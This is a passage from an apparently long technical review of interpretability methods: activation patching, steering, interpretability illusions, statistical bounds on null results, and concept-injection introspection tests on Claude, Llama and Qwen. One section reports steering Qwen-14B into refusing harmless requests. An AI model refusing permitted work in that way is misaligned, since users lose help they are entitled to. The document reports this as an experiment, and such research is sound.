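Accuracy can stay the same even when an intervention changes the logit difference a lot. Suppose only two answers are possible and the clean logit difference is 7, which gives the correct answer a probability of 99.9%. If suppression lowers the difference to 4, the correct answer still has a probability of 98.2%, so accuracy does not change even though the logit difference fell by three sevenths. Reporting the logit difference, or choosing prompts with a smaller clean difference, would reveal the effect.

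A measure based on the next token can also miss concepts that affect a whole response, such as writing in verse. Suppose an edit raises the log-probability of each token in a 100-token poem by 0.05. Each change looks like noise, but together they raise the poem's log-probability by 5, which makes the poem about 148 times as probable.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use whole responses for this reason in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They take an attention head's output from a run with the instruction to answer in verse and insert it into a run with the instruction to answer in prose. The head's score is the log-probability of the complete verse response minus that of the complete prose response. They then steer the model through the highest-scoring heads.

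To make Qwen-14B refuse harmless requests, the researchers added the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The average success rate was 46% with heads chosen by the score, 20% with heads chosen by linear probes and 25% with random heads. With another steering method, however, heads chosen by probes did better for verse (45% compared with 20%). The scoring method also requires both responses in advance, so it measures how probable particular texts become, not what the model would write by itself.

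#### What zero successes can rule out

Even a well-designed experiment with no successes does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the probability of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%. An edit that works 5% of the time would fail all 50 trials in about 8% of experiments.

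| Trials, all failures | Highest rate the data allow |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer unless the sample is very small. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials. Cheng and Zhang report an interval of 0–7% for the 50 failures they got when they replaced only the example inputs. Their upper limit is higher than 5.8% because they use a two-sided interval and a different formula.

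The bound also assumes independent trials, so fifty prompts from one template may count for little more than one.

A small sample can still show that an intervention affects one task more than another. Suppose the language swap had changed the reported language for all eight passages and the continuation for none. The continuation result alone would be consistent with the swap changing up to 31% of continuations. But if the swap were equally likely to affect either task, the probability of all eight passages differing in the same direction would be only 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The experiment would be good evidence that the swap affects reporting more than continuation, but much weaker evidence that it never affects continuation.

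### An open case: injected thoughts in Llama 405B

One recent null result still has several possible explanations. In an Anthropic study, researchers added a concept vector to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection, named the right concept, did so before its own text could have revealed the concept, and remained coherent. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

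A researcher outside the company repeated the test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has 126 layers. The main experiment injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84, with five strengths and 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and prompt format. None of the 400 trials met all four conditions, and Llama never reported an injection in 80 runs without one. Trying three other layers and more finely spaced strengths did not help. The text was coherent at low strengths but did not name the concept, and at high strengths Llama named it amid nonsense, such as long runs of the word "caps".

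Chance is unlikely to explain the results for these two concepts. With 0 successes in all 400 trials, the true rate is probably at most 0.7%. Some of the strengths could never have worked, but even if only one of the five was suitable, that leaves 0 successes in 80 trials and a true rate of probably at most 3.7%, far below Claude's 20%.

However, two concepts are a small sample. Zou and colleagues found that models locate some concepts much more easily than others. If a third of all concepts worked in Llama 60% of the time and the rest never did, the average would also be 20%, and there would be a (2/3)², or 44%, chance that two randomly chosen concepts were both ones that never work. The two concepts tested had worked in Claude, but this does not guarantee that they are easy for Llama.

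The researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's training of its largest models. The result fits this idea but does not test it, because Llama and Claude differ in much more than training. The researcher also ran Llama with 8-bit numbers to save memory, which may have distorted the activations, and probably used different injection software from Anthropic's. Outside researchers can't run the same code on Claude because its weights are not public.

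An easier task could check whether the injection works. In Zou and colleagues' ten-word test, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B named the position of an injected concept in 44% of injected runs. If the 405B model can also do this, the injection works and the model has some access to it, so the difficulty lies in naming the concept or in reporting it without a list of answers. If the 405B model fails, the software and the 8-bit precision should be investigated first. Testing more concepts, and a smaller Llama model at both levels of precision, would address the remaining doubts.

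### Checks after a null result

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Measure the concept's score immediately before and after the edit. If it barely changed, the experiment has not yet tested the concept. Also confirm that the edited position has a path to the output.
2. Run the same code on a prompt or task where the edit should work. If it fails there too, look for a problem in the software, vector or settings.
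3. Replace accuracy with the logit difference, and check the score of each answer separately. For a concept that affects a long response, score the whole response.
4. Sweep the layers and strengths on a separate set of prompts, increasing the strength until the model's answers to unrelated prompts deteriorate.
5. Patch the whole activation at the same position and layer. If this changes the answer, build a better vector, for example from average activations.
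6. If the whole patch fails, try other single positions, including the last prompt token, and then groups of positions.
7. Read the concept in later layers. If it returns, hold it at its edited value and measure the output again.
8. Calculate the largest effect that the data still allow, counting related prompts as fewer independent trials. If that effect would matter, collect more data.
9. If the edit still does nothing but works on another task with the same text, conclude that the model probably does not use this direction, at these positions and layers, for the task that failed.

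## When the output changes but the cause is unclear

If patching along a concept vector changes the model's answer, the model may represent the concept at that position and layer, but the change could have other causes. The patch may have activated a part of the network that is never active on ordinary text, or it may have directly raised the score of the answer word. A similar edit might also have worked almost anywhere else in the model.

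In most of the experiments below, "single token" means one token position. A few edit attention heads or weights instead, which affects every position.

### Dormant pathways

A patch along a vector v can change the output only if the two prompts differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a vector can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions.

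Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second coordinate, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are then h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0). Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

Now take v = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two directions. The projections onto v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. Patching B's value into A gives

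new h_A = (1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2)(1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it has for neither prompt, and the later layers respond to it. If the model then gives B's answer, v seems to carry the concept, although neither of its two components does anything by itself:

| Patch from B into A | New activation | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0) only | (−1, 0) | No |
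| Along (0, 1) only | (1, 0) | No |
| Along v | (0, −1) | Yes |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | No |

If patching part of an activation has a large effect but patching all of it has none, as in the last row, the partial patch has probably created a state that neither prompt produces.

A concept vector built from the difference between two averages would have avoided this problem. Here that difference points along (1, 0), so patching along it gives B's real activation and leaves the output unchanged. The risk is greater for directions trained to change the output, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer.

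#### An example in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the repeated-name task, where GPT-2 small should continue with the name that appears only once. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They patched at the last token, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

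The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. At 100% the names are equally likely on average, and above 100% the wrong one is more likely.

| What the patch replaced | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

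In the MLP, patching the trained direction had a large effect, but patching the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, all three patches gave similar results.

This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes in them don't affect the output. DAS could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence about what the MLP has learned.

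Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because everything the earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces by how statistically independent they are of one another, rather than by how much they affect the output.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

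Some of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that a network really uses.

Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, it computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then adds twice the second coordinate to the third, so its output equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal. Patching that coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

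The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. For the third coordinate, this leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so even the coordinate that carries the signal looks illusory by this test.

However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and the 20% depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives the full output when rescaled, so both directions pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test does not distinguish them here, so this part of the objection holds.

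The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, and that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

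The second experiment, on factual recall, trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may simply produce one memorised answer. The name task avoids this problem because its tests used new names and sentence templates.

The two groups disagree less about the results than about how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues also found the name information in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and they found almost none in the MLP. It is still unclear why patching one direction in the MLP changes the answer when patching the whole activation does not. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and patching along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in many MLPs. The result with random weights also makes their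 interpretation more plausible.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole activation into a more general check. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it, so a part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

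For instance, suppose the output in the two-dimensional example is 3 times the second coordinate. Patching along v gives (0, −1) and changes the output by −3. Patching along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1) and changes the output by +3. The two effects add up to 0, which is the effect of patching the whole activation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often produces an excess of this kind, even in the residual stream. In one test, they had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge a film review and patched the last activation before the output. Replacing that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, but patching only the direction DAS found had three times that effect.

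The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours directions that overshoot. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole prompt, most of the overshoot disappeared. This happened across fourteen models, which is good evidence that the objective caused it.

By this standard, even the good direction in the name task overshoots a little, since it removed 141% of the logit difference and the whole activation removed 124%. It may still be the right direction, but the extra 17 percentage points are not further evidence for it.

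### Activations that ordinary text does not produce

Many edits create activations that the model would never reach on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, where the unusual part of the activation has no effect on later layers, from pernicious ones, where it activates a dormant pathway that changes the output.

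Large edits, such as the injections described earlier that were three to six times as long as the activation, can push an activation outside its normal range, but so can small ones. For example, suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1, with one day at (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.8), which lies inside the circle and represents no day.

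Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether an edit's distance from natural activations shows if the edit should be distrusted. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt reached, so the pathway never affected an unedited run. For each edit, they could then switch the pathways off and see whether the new answer depended on them.

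The experiments patched the residual stream at one token position in two tasks. The model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and the right verb form after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

Two common measures, an edited activation's distance to the nearest natural activation and its distance from the local pattern formed by its neighbours, failed to identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, their AUROC scores were 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success that depended on the pathway above one that didn't. The edits that depended on it were, if anything, closer to natural activations.

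#### Checking the later layers

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They repeat the edited run but clamp every MLP neuron in those layers to its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the edit then loses much of its effect, it probably depended on unusual activity.

This test worked well (AUROC 0.82–1.00) when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It worked much less well when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

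DAS readily used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it in models whose pathways visibly affected individual neurons, the pathways produced more than half of the effect in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task at the final token, but only when DAS was prevented from using the directions that normally carry the information. All these figures could be too low, because the test often misses unusual combinations of normal values.

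So the original warning was right about what training can find, but there is little evidence that ordinary patches often succeed in this way. The warning matters most for edits that use the output to choose their direction, such as DAS and the iLens gradient edit.

### Whether a successful edit shows the location

Even an edit that stays within the normal range may not show where the model represents a concept. The first clear evidence of this came from weight editing. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to find the layers that store a fact, then used ROME to edit an MLP in one of them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers that causal tracing identifies.

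They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. The correlation between the two measurements was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. But the average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. The high scores are still evidence against using edits to find a fact, because an edit that works in nearly every layer can't show which one stores it.

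Hase and colleagues found similar results with other localisation methods, editing methods, models and datasets. The noise in causal tracing can distort a layer sweep, but it therefore probably doesn't explain why tracing failed to predict editing success. Tracing did predict success in a modified task, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

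Makelov and colleagues later suggested a mechanism. They showed that in layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. ROME may therefore be able to create a new route to an answer in an MLP that never stored the fact. This is a problem for anyone who takes a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored, though not for someone who only wants to change the model.

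#### Optimal edits at random places

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with edits to activations. It started from an earlier method for making a model more truthful. That method trains a probe on each attention head, selects the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a vector to those heads' outputs. The edit applies to every token the model generates, so it is not limited to one token position.

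Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 selected attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They built each head's vector from the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. Using the selected heads gave much better answers, scored by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would take this as strong evidence that these heads represent truthfulness.

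The next experiment replaced these simple vectors with the best ones that training could find. Wang and Veitch trained a small weight change to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely, but allowed it to act only through the chosen heads. It has the form

new r = r + (a · o) W b

where r is the residual stream after the layer, o contains the outputs of its heads, and W is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Training chooses a and b, and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set.

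With the selected heads, this edit worked about as well as training without any restriction on the heads. But it often worked equally well with the random sets, including sets that had seemed ineffective before. The researchers then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for 5 of them, editing that head alone matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had a high probing accuracy. If the same proportion held across all 1,024 heads, more than 200 would work alone, although a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

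*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* concludes that such edits are evidence for localisation only in the trivial sense that an edit at this place can change this behaviour. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have some connection to how the model scores answers it is given.

The experiment is strong evidence against inferring a location from a trained edit, but weaker evidence against inferring one from a simple concept vector, because simple vectors have no training objective that can create the behaviour at an arbitrary place. Simple vectors did work better at the selected heads in the first comparison. But Wang and Veitch point out that the method chose those heads because they separate true from false answers well, so their vectors may also have been less noisy.

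Applying the same vector at different positions avoids this problem. In the rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same edit changed the last word when applied at the line break and had no effect at other positions. This is evidence about that vector at that position, but a different vector might work elsewhere.

### Interactions between two places

An edit can also have a real effect that depends on the state of another part of the model. Suppose replacing the output of head B raises the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher might assume that the same replacement would still raise it by 0.5 after a change to head A, an earlier head that feeds into B. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time may be unable to test this assumption.

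Let a and b be numbers that summarise the two heads' outputs, both 0 in the clean run, and suppose that B normally copies A, so b = a. Compare two possible mechanisms for the logit difference:

mechanism 1: y = a + b

mechanism 2: y = a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

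If the researcher patches only A, b − a stays 0 because B recomputes, and if the researcher patches only B, a is 0. The extra term is 0 in both cases, whatever values the researcher tries, so only patching A and B together can reveal it.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how many such terms could go unnoticed. They considered all mechanisms that are polynomials of degree 3 or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Patching A alone covers one line of states, and patching B alone covers another. A cubic along a line has 4 coefficients, and the two lines share the clean run, so together they provide 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints. The other 3 dimensions, or 30.0%, are undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and only 16 constraints, which leaves 40 dimensions, or 71.4%, undetermined.

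These percentages describe a space of possible formulas, not the probability that a real circuit contains a hidden interaction. They also depend on the assumption that the connections between the sites are linear, apart from a constant. For some other connections, such as an idealised softmax, single-site patching would miss no polynomial term.

In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching always detected every cubic term to some extent. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the researchers had predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together.

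#### The four-run test

A direct test needs no assumption about polynomials. It measures the effect of B twice, once with A clean and once with A replaced. The logit differences below are invented:

| Run | Output of head A | Output of head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | Clean | 3.0 |
| 2 | Clean | Replaced | 3.5 |
| 3 | Replaced | Held at its clean value | 2.0 |
| 4 | Replaced | Replaced | 2.6 |

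The effect of B is 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 with A clean and 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 with A replaced. The difference, 0.1, is the interaction. The researcher has to hold B at its clean value in run 3, because B would otherwise change when A is replaced. Ordinary single-site patching leaves out runs 3 and 4.

Kadu and colleagues applied this test to heads in GPT-2 small that work together on the task with the repeated name. Head A causes later heads to ignore the repeated name, and head B copies the other name to the output. The researchers tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair of heads and each prompt. In the median case, the root-mean-square interaction across the combinations was 2.62% of B's typical effect, whereas in the invented example it would be 20%. Some single combinations had larger interactions, and the median of the maximum values was 17.4%.

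In a replication on 24 new prompts, the size of the interaction stayed within both limits the researchers had set in advance. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

For these heads, adding the separate effects is a good approximation. But the test fixes B's output, so it does not measure how A changes that output, which is A's main role in the published account of this circuit. The test also covers only one well-studied circuit in a small model. The method applies just as well to concept edits at two token positions, if the researcher holds the later position at its clean value in run 3.

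### Edits that produce the answer directly

A concept vector may also point partly towards the answer word. Suppose adding one unit of a "France" vector to the last activation at the final position raises the logit of "Paris" by 0.3. Adding 10 units would raise it by 3, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as probable relative to any word whose logit stays the same. This can happen without any later layer using the concept of France.

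A researcher can measure this direct effect by repeating the edit while holding the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers at their clean values. Any change that remains comes directly from the added vector. Asking a question whose answer is not the concept word itself also helps, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant".

The problem is harder when the model has to report the edit. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for an intervention that produces an accurate report that doesn't depend on the internal state it describes. For example, adding an "ocean" vector makes a model more likely to talk about the ocean, so the model may say that the injected thought is about the ocean without having detected the injection.

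According to the post, the first part of the answer, that an injection took place, is better evidence, because a vector for "ocean" has nothing to do with being injected. A reader objected that the vector might push the model to bring up the ocean, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" is a natural way to do that. In response, one of the Anthropic researchers changed the prompt so that a model answering "no" could also talk about a concept of its choice. The results were similar, which makes the reader's explanation less likely.

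#### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the two parts of the report separately. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered. These are the results at the best layer for each measure, among coherent answers:

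| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in any of its clean runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When Qwen named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Qwen also gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, so "apple" seems to be its default answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that a correct name comes from the vector's direct influence on the text.

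The wrong guesses alone are not enough for this conclusion, because they come only from trials in which the model failed to name the concept and cannot show what happened when it succeeded. Two further experiments are better evidence. Qwen named the right concept much less often when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. When the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, correct naming improved by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4.

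The detection results also depend on the layer and the prompt. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, so its answers there probably reflect a bias towards "yes". At a layer where this bias was weaker, it still answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injections more often than that. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the injection question with unrelated factual ones to check for this bias, and concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for introspection. Lederman and Mahowald, however, found little bias towards "yes" on simple unrelated questions.

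Even when detection is "content-agnostic" and the model cannot name the concept, the vector's direction seems to matter. In the ten-word test by Zou and colleagues, random vectors of the same length rarely led to a correct report.

These results also help explain why a researcher who injected concepts mainly at layer 84 had earlier failed to find that Llama-3.1-405B could detect them. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, while at layer 80 Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent trials. Llama can identify injected concepts to some extent, so Anthropic's training cannot be the only source of this ability.

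### Follow-up experiments

Each alternative explanation predicts a different result in a further experiment:

| Possible explanation | Follow-up experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit activated a dormant pathway | Patch the whole activation at the same place, then repeat the original edit with later neurons clamped to their normal ranges | The whole patch does little, and clamping removes the original effect |
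| Training exaggerated the effect | Retrain the direction to match the effect of the whole patch | The excess disappears |
| The edit would work almost anywhere | Train equally flexible edits at randomly chosen places | They work about as well |
| The effect depends on another position or head | Run the four-run test on both places | The interaction is large compared with the original effect |
| The edit is too strong | Reduce it until the concept's score is within the range of ordinary prompts | The effect appears only outside this range |
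| The vector raises the answer word directly | Hold the outputs of all later layers at their clean values | Most of the effect remains |
| The model reports an injection without knowing its content | Name one concept in the question and inject either that concept or another | The model says "yes" equally often in both cases, but not in clean runs |

The first test can be ambiguous, because a whole patch may also have no effect when two real signals cancel out. To check, the researcher can remove each signal separately in an ordinary run, using directions chosen without reference to the output. If both signals are real, the two removals should move the answer in opposite ways.
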